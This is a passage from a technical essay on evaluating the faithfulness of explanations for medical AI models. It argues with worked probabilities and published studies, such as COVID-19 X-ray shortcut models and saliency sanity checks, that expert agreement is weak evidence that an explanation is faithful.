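They then raised the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. Every digit's score went up equally, so the model's predictions and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. But the largest contribution now came from an empty corner of the image, and the hit rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Whether the second explanation is faithful depends on what it is meant to show. The corner pixel contributes most to the score for "7" but nothing to the choice of 7 over 1, so someone could reasonably reject it as a reason for reading a 7. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces such disputes to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as what an explanation is meant to show about the model and which comparisons test whether it does. Classifying an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful,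 as the next calculation does, is therefore a simplification.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement could still be evidence of faithfulness without proving it. A likelihood ratio expresses how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement if faithful) / P(agreement if unfaithful)

odds of faithfulness after agreement = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 makes faithfulness more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

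The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. If the model reasons like experts, a faithful explanation wins their agreement 90% of the time. If the model reasons differently, a faithful explanation wins agreement only 10% of the time, because it accurately reports something experts find odd. An unfaithful explanation wins agreement 50% of the time in either case. Let q be the chance that the model reasons like experts, and assume that this chance is the same for faithful and unfaithful explanations. Then:

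P(agreement if faithful) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

An evaluator might start with even odds that an explanation is faithful and think the model is 80% likely to reason like experts. The probability that a faithful explanation would agree with experts is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for an unfaithful one. If the explanation does agree, the chance that it is faithful rises to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

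| Chance that the model reasons like experts | How often unfaithful explanations win agreement | Likelihood ratio | Chance of faithfulness after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.48 | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.80 | 64% |
| 80% | 10% | 7.40 | 88% |

In the second row, expert agreement makes an explanation slightly less likely to be faithful. The model probably doesn't reason like experts, so an accurate account of its reasoning would probably surprise them.

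The third row may describe fluent written text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful. Heat maps can have the same problem. An edge detector traces outlines in an image without using the model, yet its maps look like sensible explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, warns that people can't tell just by looking which maps depend on the model.

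The last two rows show that agreement is strong evidence only if experts rarely agree with unfaithful explanations. Even if we were certain that the model reasons like experts, the chance of faithfulness would rise only to 64%. Agreement with unfaithful explanations would be rare if their errors were random, since five inputs picked at random from 22 almost never match four of an expert's five. But the errors of real explanation methods aren't random. And if the developers gave the model only medically sensible inputs, almost any list of its top inputs will look reasonable to a doctor who is simply asked to approve it.

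For agreement to make faithfulness more likely, 0.1 + 0.8q has to be greater than u, the rate at which unfaithful explanations win agreement. The break-even point is therefore:

q = (u − 0.1) / 0.8

When u is 50%, agreement counts in favour of faithfulness only if the model is more than 50% likely to reason like experts. When u is 90%, the break-even point is 100%, so agreement can't count in favour of faithfulness however likely the model is to reason like experts. The starting odds don't affect the break-even point.

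Testing more patients may not solve the problem. Suppose that a method is initially as likely to be faithful as not, and that experts agree with its explanations for ten patients in a row. Suppose also that the model has an 80% chance of reasoning like experts for all ten patients, and otherwise does so for none. If an unfaithful method has a separate 50% chance of pleasing experts with each patient, ten agreements make faithfulness more than 99% likely. But perhaps half of unfaithful methods always please experts and the other half never do. An unfaithful method still has a 50% chance of pleasing experts with a single patient, but ten agreements now make faithfulness only about 62% likely, the same as one agreement would. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a method can fail to please experts, and testing more patients won't reveal this if the method always pleases them.

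### When the model predicts better than experts

A model that outperforms experts may or may not reason differently from them, depending on how it gets its advantage. If it does reason differently, q would be low.

A model that outperforms experts may use the same cues they do but combine them better. In Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis, the formulas had no information that the experts lacked, so their advantage came from using the shared cues better. A faithful list of such a model's top inputs could look familiar to doctors even if the model were much more accurate than they are. The order of importance might not look familiar, so q can be high when evaluators score which inputs appear and lower when they score the ranking.

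The model may also use information that experts don't, such as a faint pattern in an image. A faithful explanation would then be unfamiliar to them even though the model's reasons are good. Or the model may look better than experts because it has found a shortcut, such as using the antibiotic orders in the hospital's records.

Developers can investigate this by building a second model that receives only the cues experts name. If it predicts much less accurately than the original, the original is probably using other inputs too, and q should be lower. If the two are equally accurate, the other inputs aren't needed for that accuracy, although the original might still use them.

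### What disagreement can mean

When a doctor rejects an explanation, the fault may lie with the explanation, the model or the doctor. The same illustrative numbers give a sense of how often each would happen. Take 1,000 explanations, half of them faithful, with unfaithful ones winning agreement 50% of the time. Experts would reject the following:

| Rejected explanations | Model 80% likely to reason like experts | Model 40% likely to reason like experts |
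|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, and the model reasons like experts | 200 | 100 |
| Faithful, and the model reasons differently | 90 | 270 |
| Unfaithful, and the model reasons differently | 50 | 150 |
| Faithful, and the model reasons like experts | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 380 | 540 |

If the model probably reasons like experts, the explanations they reject are usually unfaithful. But if it probably doesn't, 290 of the 540 rejected explanations are faithful, so a developer who discards every rejected explanation would lose more faithful ones than unfaithful ones.

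When experts reject a faithful explanation of a model that reasons differently from them, the model is at fault if the explanation exposes a shortcut, and the experts are at fault if it describes a sound pattern they haven't learned. An expert may also reject a faithful explanation of a model that reasons like an expert, perhaps because the expert's priorities differ from those of a colleague who would have approved it.

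Wang and Wang argue that explanations are for finding mismatches with human knowledge, and that evaluators should blame the model when they find one. They are right about the purpose of explanations. Blaming the model works for their linear model because they knew its explanation was exact. Nobody knows that about a LIME explanation of a hospital model, so when one looks odd, the fault could just as easily be in the explanation as in the model.

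A doctor's rejection of an explanation is still a good reason to investigate. The hospital could remove the antibiotic orders from a patient's record and see whether the risk score changes, which would help to tell a faulty explanation from a faulty model. If the score changes, the doctor would then need to judge whether the orders are a sound basis for the prediction.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

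Plausibility is nevertheless a very common criterion. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, cite a review in which 62 of 181 papers on explanation methods used it, making it the most common of 12 criteria. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue in detail that evaluators should not score explanation methods by plausibility and that developers should not optimise for it.

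They argue that people who judge an explanation's plausibility already assume that it is faithful, so a method tuned only to please these people can mislead them about the model.

They also argue that plausibility adds nothing once an explanation is faithful and easy to understand. A faithful explanation already shows how the model works, and making it more like a human's doesn't show anything more. If developers make explanations more plausible while keeping them equally faithful, the model itself has to be changed to use human reasons, which may make it less accurate.

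Plausible explanations are often easier to understand, and Jin and colleagues think this is because people can fill in what is missing. In their research with neurosurgeons, a model graded a brain tumour and a heat map highlighted part of the scan. The doctors had to work out which feature the map was highlighting and why it indicated that grade, which they could do when the feature was a familiar sign. They preferred maps that missed some important regions to maps that included unexpected ones, because the unexpected regions confused them. Jin and colleagues propose adding a description of the highlighted feature, so that doctors can follow even an unfamiliar reason. This seems right, and it separates whether doctors understood the explanation from whether they liked the reason, which a single approval rating combines.

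In a later version of the paper, Jin and colleagues also argue that a plausibility score depends on both the model and the explanation method. They compare the method to a telescope, which isn't responsible for what it reveals. When they evaluated 12 methods on two tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee injuries, the methods' average plausibility scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated. A hospital therefore can't assume that the method doctors liked best on one model will be the most plausible on the next.

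### The harm of optimising for plausibility

Jin and colleagues' most serious criticism is that optimising for plausibility produces more misleading explanations. They call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction it explains is wrong. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be misleading in this sense if the model used sensible cues and still got the answer wrong.

The harm arises because we normally take a colleague's good reasons for a diagnosis as a sign that the diagnosis is right. If an AI gives equally good reasons for its right and wrong answers, users who don't notice will trust it too much, and those who do may stop trusting it even when it is right. Jin and colleagues saw such misplaced trust in their own research, when a neurosurgeon was satisfied with an explanation and said he could trust a prediction that was wrong. In 2025, they called using plausibility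 as a criterion "scientifically invalid and unethical" and compared it to rewarding auditors for positive reports, when an auditor's job is to find problems.

In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 brain scans, saw the AI's grade and its heat map, and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't, and plausible maps still seemed to increase agreement after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was. But doctors who thought the AI's grade was wrong may also have given its map a lower rating for that reason. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only a weak sign that a doctor accepted the AI's suggestion.

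The other analysis covered 16 explanation methods on the brain tumour task. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a higher percentage of misleading explanations. This was almost bound to happen, because the models' predictions were the same for every method, so a method that makes explanations generally more plausible will do so for the wrong predictions too. It will also do so for the right ones, which were about 89% of the total. An earlier result from the same researchers is more telling. On the same two medical tasks, they found that plausibility scores did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. If that is typical, a doctor can't use the plausibility of an explanation to catch the AI's mistakes.

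### Plausibility as an intermediate measure

Jin and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring plausibility, but as a stand-in for a person's reaction to an explanation, and then to check whether that reaction is useful for some goal. If the goal is to catch wrong predictions, the evaluator calculates how strongly plausibility correlates with the predictions' correctness. If it is to detect shortcuts, the evaluator checks whether plausibility falls when the model relies on one.

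Here is an invented example, for a model that is right 90% of the time:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanations when the model is right | 90% | 80% |
| Plausible explanations when the model is wrong | 90% | 30% |
| Plausible explanations overall | 90% | 75% |
| Chance that the model is right, given a plausible explanation | 90% | 96% |
| Chance that the model is right, given an implausible explanation | 90% | 72% |

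An evaluator who wants plausible explanations would choose A, although A's explanations carry no information about whether the model is right. B would score higher on Jin and colleagues' measure. On their brain tumour task, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for real methods.

Method B could still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its decision. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by making faithfulness a separate requirement, which evaluators have to test another way.

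### When agreement does carry information

The best reply to these objections is that there is good reason to expect some models to use the cues that experts use. For those models, q is high in the likelihood calculation.

One such case is a model that learns from experts' labels. If radiologists decided which training images count as "malignant", the model is trained to reproduce their verdicts, and using the features that influenced those verdicts is an obvious way to do it. This holds even when the radiologists are wrong, because the model learns their mistakes too. However, a label records an expert's conclusion and not the reasons for it, so the model can still reach the same conclusion in another way.

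In the other case, established science has identified the relevant inputs. Suppose only three of a model's ten inputs affect an outcome, and the other seven are unrelated to the outcome and to those three. If the model predicts the outcome well on new cases, it must be using at least one of the three. An expert who knows the science could then reject an explanation that listed only the other seven, and would be right about the model as well as the subject. Hospital data rarely meet this condition, because an input such as a doctor's order can stand in for the symptoms that prompted it.

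Comparing a model's explanations with human annotations assumes that a model with accurate predictions has learned the intended reasons, according to DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods. Wang and Wang tested an extreme exception. They took an untrained image network with random weights and altered photographs, in ways people couldn't see, until the network labelled them correctly. It reached 99.956% accuracy on the altered photographs, while a trained version of the same network got 72.230% on ordinary ones. Because they tailored the photographs to the network, the result is weak evidence of how often normal models reason strangely. But it shows that accuracy alone doesn't justify the assumption, so evaluators need some further reason to think the model uses the experts' cues.

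Developers can also try to make a model reason more like experts. Jin and colleagues concede that training for plausibility may help here. If the explanation method is a fixed procedure, the training can only change the model, and may push it towards predictions that are "right for the right reasons". They credit this improvement to the model, not the explanation method. But a higher score doesn't prove that the model has changed its reasons. Resetting the weights of one corner pixel could raise the hit rate of Wang and Wang's digit model from 0% back to 100% without changing any predictions. Training a language model to write more acceptable reasoning carries a similar risk, because it may change only what the model writes.

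Even when q is high, agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if unfaithful explanations win agreement less often than faithful ones. If a model is 95% likely to reason like experts and unfaithful explanations win agreement just 10% of the time, agreement raises the chance of faithfulness from 50% to 90%. If unfaithful explanations win agreement 95% of the time, the chance falls slightly, to 48%. Unfaithful written explanations may often win agreement about that easily in the fields where the science is most settled. A language model trained on medical textbooks can list the accepted signs of sepsis regardless of how it reached its answer, and a doctor would have no reason to object.

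## Experiments where expert agreement and faithfulness part

Several experiments on real networks have produced the mismatches between expert agreement and faithfulness that could occur in the imaginary hospital. Most use images, because an evaluator can lay a heat map over a photograph or an X-ray and compare it with what an expert would mark. The best-known experiments date from before 2025, and later researchers have disputed some of them.

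### Heat maps from a scrambled network

An image network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it multiplies signals by as they pass between layers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (saliency maps are heat maps), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced these weights with random values, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights were left. At each step they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals. A map that describes what the network has learned should change a lot when that learning is gone.

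The simplest method they tested, the gradient, shows how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps changed substantially, and so did those from GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that produces sharper, more attractive pictures by discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its maps and those from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, barely changed on any network or set of images the researchers used.

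A second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising. The network matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had scrambled the weights in several blocks of layers. When the researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, the new maps still ranked the pixels much as the originals did. When they took the sign into account, the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. A viewer would have seen roughly the same bird, even though the map no longer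 matched the original on which pixels were evidence for the label.

Adebayo and colleagues did not ask any experts to judge the maps. But an agreement score depends only on the map and the expert's markings, so an unchanged map gets the same score. An ornithologist's outline of the bird would match Guided Backprop's map about equally well before and after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones.

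It is less clear whether Guided Backprop should have failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) pointed out that the test images mostly showed one centred object. Even an untrained network responds to the only object in the picture, so its map may resemble a trained network's even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right map was known and would differ from an untrained network's. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for untrained ones. The plain gradient did the same, so the improved test gave no reason to prefer either method. The tasks were fairly simple, and Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a useful explanation has to depend on the model.

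Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that random noise does extremely well on the test. Two noisy maps have almost nothing in common, so a method can look sensitive to the network just by being noisy. The other is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever happens above them, and a faithful map should leave it dark both times. Some similarity is therefore correct. (This second objection has less force once the scrambling has reached the bottom layer.)

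They also covered the highlighted regions with a blurred copy of the image and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, which is nearly the reverse of the 2018 ranking. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result of the scrambling test can also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights.

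Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of network, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites it as evidence that looking at a map isn't enough to judge its faithfulness. That conclusion has held up better in the dispute than the verdict on Guided Backprop. Whoever is right about the reason, a viewer may still be unable to tell a trained network's map of an ordinary photograph from a scrambled network's map.

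### COVID-19 models that read the labels on the film

In the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021, and the figures here are from the preprint.)

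The training data made it easy for a model to learn shortcuts. In the first dataset, all 408 COVID-positive X-rays came from a collection of published figures and other online images, and all 112,120 negative ones came from one US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, medical or not, would predict the diagnosis perfectly. In the second dataset, both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain, which made shortcuts seem less likely, but the positive X-rays came from several hospitals and the negative ones from only one.

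The networks did well on new X-rays from the sources they had trained on. But when DeGrave and colleagues took networks trained on the first dataset and tested them on the second, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the second dataset also did badly on the first. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so mild cases with no visible signs did not explain it.

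Heat maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked the maps by experiment. They took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the side markers. Here is what happened to the model's odds that the patient had COVID-19, converted from the log odds in the paper:

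| X-ray | Effect of swapping the marker | Random patches of the same size with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 | Odds fell about 280-fold | None of 1,000 |
| Without COVID-19 | Odds rose about a million-fold | 4 of 1,000 |

The swap shows that the marker affected the output, and the random patches show that the effect wasn't just a reaction to tampering. The swap used only one pair of images, so it can't measure the marker's average importance. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds, apparently because patients' positions differed between the sources.

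The networks had also learned some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, it clouded the lungs and altered the markers. They concluded that only a minority of the diagnostic networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

A heat map over the letter "L" would score near zero against a radiologist's outline of the lungs. An evaluator who chose explanation methods by their agreement with radiologists would therefore have tended to reject the maps that exposed the fault. A map always bright over the lungs would have scored much better, as the plain lung outline at first did in the eye-tracking study.

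This discovery still required medical knowledge. Someone had to know that a side marker has nothing to do with COVID-19 to recognize that the odd-looking map was worth investigating. It would have been a mistake to treat the radiologist's objection as evidence against the explanation.

Another COVID-19 study, by Bassi and Attux, comes closer to showing expert agreement alongside a hidden problem. They used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that the heat maps showed areas radiologists consider important were also relevant to the network, but that the experiments still revealed bias from the datasets. If the first network removed most of the image outside the lungs, the maps could have highlighted little besides the lungs.

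A heat map can also highlight the right place when the model's reason is unsound. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. In COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, an image's sharpness and contrast predicted its label. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a model that used them could produce a heat map in exactly the region a radiologist would choose. The map could even be faithful about the location without showing that the model relied on sharpness and contrast there.

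### Cues that experts don't use

A side marker is easy to recognize as a bad reason once somebody notices it. Photographs of the back of the eye are a harder case, because a network found something real in them that ophthalmologists had no established way to read. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) reports that the network could tell male patients from female ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 on both sets of patients used for testing. Given one photograph of each sex, it would rank them correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

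The researchers asked three ophthalmologists to look at heat maps for this and other predictions, such as age and blood pressure. They shuffled all 800 maps together and didn't tell the ophthalmologists what any map was meant to explain. The ophthalmologists only ticked which parts of the eye each one highlighted. Of the 100 maps for the patient's sex, they agreed that 78% highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and that 71% highlighted blood vessels. Half highlighted nothing specific. (A map could highlight more than one of these.)

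This was a sensible use of experts. They know the anatomy of the eye, so they could describe where a map was bright, and because they didn't know the prediction, they couldn't favour the parts that seemed medically relevant. But they couldn't see which property of the disc or the vessels the network had used, which might have been width, colour, angle or some combination. The maps showed researchers where to look, but didn't give doctors a reason for the prediction that they could check in the next patient.

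No one could have calculated a meaningful agreement score either, because ophthalmologists had no reasons of their own for this judgment and so couldn't supply a reference answer. Any such answer would have been based on guesses about where the difference ought to be, and a faithful map would have scored well only if those guesses were right. The network's accuracy is good evidence that the photographs contain a usable cue, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful.

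Chest X-rays provide a second example, in which the feature a network might use is less desirable. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, and still did so well at new hospitals. A radiologist would not give a patient's sex as a sign of COVID-19 in the lungs. But if more men than women in a dataset had tested positive, a network could use sex to improve its predictions, and this would also help at any hospital with the same imbalance.

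Testing a model at other hospitals may not reveal every shortcut. It exposed the side markers because they stopped working on new data. A patient's sex might keep working, so the model would look accurate even if its output depended little on the patient's lungs. Including sex might be reasonable if the hospital wants an estimate of how likely the patient is to have COVID-19. But if it wants a reading of the X-ray for a doctor to combine with the patient's other details, sex would be counted twice.

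### When the heat map and the radiologist disagree

In these examples, researchers could find out independently what the network was doing, or at least that it was doing something real. Most comparisons with experts rely only on the heat map and the expert's markings. The largest such study on chest X-rays probably best illustrates how little a poor match can establish.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to measure how well radiologists agree with each other. The main comparison used only X-rays where the finding was present and the network had detected it, so that wrong diagnoses would not lower the heat maps' scores.

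All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. GradCAM was generally the best of the seven. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its brightest point landed inside the reference outline 29.4% less often, on average, than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. But GradCAM overlapped the reference outlines more than the radiologists did for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

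The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show the difficulty. The network was excellent at detecting them, with an AUC of 0.969. Yet the brightest point of GradCAM's map was on the device only 35.7% of the time, and the average IoU was 0.163. At least three explanations fit these numbers:

- The network looked at the device, and GradCAM drew the map badly. A thin wire is hard to trace with a blurry map.
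- The network looked at something else that tends to accompany devices, such as the way staff position very ill patients, and GradCAM reported this correctly.
- The network looked at part of the device, and the map was right, but the radiologists had outlined the whole thing because their task was to mark where it was.

The first would be a reason to change the explanation method, the second to distrust the network, and the third to change the reference, but the score is the same in each case. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the network or the heat-map method was responsible. They also found that GradCAM matched the radiologists better when the network was more confident. Confident predictions might rely more on the right region, or obvious abnormalities might just be easier both to detect and to highlight.

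Comparing several methods on one network does not necessarily solve this, although it does ensure that any difference between their scores comes from the methods. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It scores explanations by how well they cover the parts of the ECG that clinical guidelines use.

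That reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show which method is more faithful. Suppose a network relies entirely on a side marker, and one method highlights the marker while another highlights the lungs. The difference in their agreement with radiologists comes entirely from the methods, but the method that highlights the lungs scores higher even though it is wrong about what the network uses.

*Beyond Local Inspection* says it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It treats the network as a stand-in for the medical pattern because the network is accurate on held-out data (AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99) and the study uses only correctly detected cases. The COVID-19 networks were also accurate on held-out data from their own sources. ECGs may be safer than those badly assembled datasets, but accuracy alone can't show that they are.

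Another approach is to build a network whose map is part of its calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* divides an X-ray into patches, assesses them separately and combines the results, so its map shows what each patch contributed. Its average AUC on Saporta and colleagues' ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. If such a map misses the radiologist's outline, the evaluator can rule out that the map is wrong about which patches counted, but still doesn't know what the network responded to within a patch.

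Doctors may also fail to distinguish a flawed network from a flawed map of it. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged heat maps from a network that diagnosed a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic" and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the system as a whole, and the other two leaned towards distrust. They may have been right about the system, but a blurry map of a good network would have given them the same impression.

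### What doctors trust when they know an explanation is unfaithful

These radiologists had no measure of faithfulness. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested what happens when people have one. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to recommend or reject AI models based on the models' explanations.

The main task used chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Participants first classified each image. They then saw a highlighted region, which was either medically relevant or not, and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, which was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers had taught participants what the score meant. They invented both the highlights and the scores so that they could combine them freely. They told participants that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97%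 accurate. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

Here is how much each change raised the average answer:

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong region to right region, high faithfulness score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Wrong region to right region, low faithfulness score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Low to high faithfulness score, right region | 0.82 | 0.32 |
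| Low to high faithfulness score, wrong region | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Averaging the rows in pairs, the highlighted region affected doctors' trust about three times as much as the faithfulness score did.

The doctors' 1.81 is what a careful evaluator would want, because when an explanation is faithful, a highlight in the wrong region is a good reason to reject the model. The 1.11 is troubling. A faithfulness score of 0.05 means that the explanation almost never matches what the model does, so the location of the highlight gives almost no information about the model. Doctors still trusted the model much more when the highlight was in the right place. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

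The researchers found the same pattern with butterflies. They taught students, but not doctors, how to tell male monarch butterflies from females. Moving the highlight to the correct part of the wing then raised the students' trust by 1.50 when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.05 when it was low. The highlighted region had made almost no difference to the students' trust on X-rays, where they didn't know which region mattered. A short lesson was apparently enough to produce the bias, so medical training itself is probably not the cause.

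Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak. Only one of the four faithfulness effects for laypeople across the X-ray and butterfly tasks was statistically significant, and neither of the students' effects on X-rays was. The doctors' effect of 0.82 was larger than any of the students' but narrowly missed the significance threshold. (The paper gives this threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is 0.0014, which also fits its results.) The students may have had little basis for their judgments.

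The study was small, and a numerical faithfulness score is less vivid than a highlighted lung. Doctors might pay more attention to faithfulness if a display withheld unfaithful explanations or showed the effect of altering the image. But doctors in an ordinary hospital have even less information than these participants, because they get no faithfulness score.

### The measured correlation

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured expert agreement and faithfulness on the same explanations and found no detectable relationship between them. If the two had risen and fallen together, evaluators could have used the easier measurement as a rough substitute for the harder one.

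Their measure of faithfulness keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the rest, and checks how much of the model's original score survives. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. It gives an empty text 0.50, and "gorgeous seductive" alone 0.72. The share of the signal that survives is:

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

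They then repeat this with 50 random word sets of the same size. If the explanation's words beat 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. The comparison matters because some texts are so easy to classify that almost any small set of words would be enough.

Agreement was the IoU between the explanation's top words and the words that people had highlighted as reasons. The test used e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides how two sentences are related, such as whether one contradicts the other. For each of three language models, tested on about 400 examples, the correlation between agreement and win rate was between −0.04 and 0.04.

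A sample of this size could easily miss a weak relationship. Basu and Chakraborty calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. Measurement error also pulls correlations towards zero, and the win rate is far from perfect. For one model on this dataset, it was 86.4% when the researchers deleted the other words but 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples.

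A rough calculation suggests how much this could hide. With 400 examples, an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a value of up to about 0.14. If random error accounted for half of the variation in each measure, the correlation between the underlying qualities could be up to:

0.14 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.28

Even then, agreement would account for only about 8% of the variation in faithfulness. The figure of one half is a guess, but only very large errors could hide a strong relationship.

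The people who highlighted the words were general annotators, not domain experts, and the sentences were about everyday scenes, so the result is only indirect evidence about doctors. Experts might do better if their reasons were closer to the model's, or worse if the model had found cues they didn't know. However, medical language models can cite familiar reasons that they didn't use. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a 2026 study of clinical decision support, found that only 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven their answers.

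Some researchers now routinely measure both expert agreement and faithfulness. *From Principles to Practice*, a study of AI for satellite images, scores explanations against expert-derived references, then tests the same explanation methods by deleting and restoring parts of the input.

Expert agreement and faithfulness can still go together when comparing whole models. *LExT* (2025), which scores language models' written explanations on medical questions, rates Llama and Gemma high on both and Phi 3.5 and Meditron low on both. This may be because generally capable models do better at everything.

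Such a pattern might help a developer decide which model to try first, but it doesn't help a physician looking at one patient's explanation from a model the hospital has already bought. The physician needs to know whether the explanations that look right from this model are the faithful ones. For the three language models in Basu and Chakraborty's test, expert agreement gave almost no indication of whether an explanation was faithful.

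## Testing an explanation against the model it explains

A hospital can test whether explanations of its sepsis screen are faithful by running experiments on the model instead of asking a physician. One experiment is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, but this only shows whether the explanation depends on the model at all. Other tests check whether the explanation names the inputs the model uses.

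### Removing what the explanation names

The most direct test is to remove the inputs an explanation names and see whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores for this:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the whole input, r is the part the explanation names, and m is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. If r drove the prediction, the model should be much less confident without it, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. The model should also be almost as confident with r alone, so a low sufficiency score is good.

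Suppose the imaginary hospital model gives a patient a sepsis risk of 0.72 and relies mainly on the staff's orders. An evaluator "removes" an input by replacing it with a typical value.

| The screen lists | Risk without these inputs | Risk with only these inputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procalcitonin, breathing, blood pressure | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Test and antibiotic orders | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

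Both scores favour the list of orders, which is the faithful one, although a physician would prefer the other.

The scores depend on how confident the model was to begin with. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the original predicted risk, which is 0.72 for this patient, because the risk can't fall below zero. The scores also depend on how many inputs the evaluator removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

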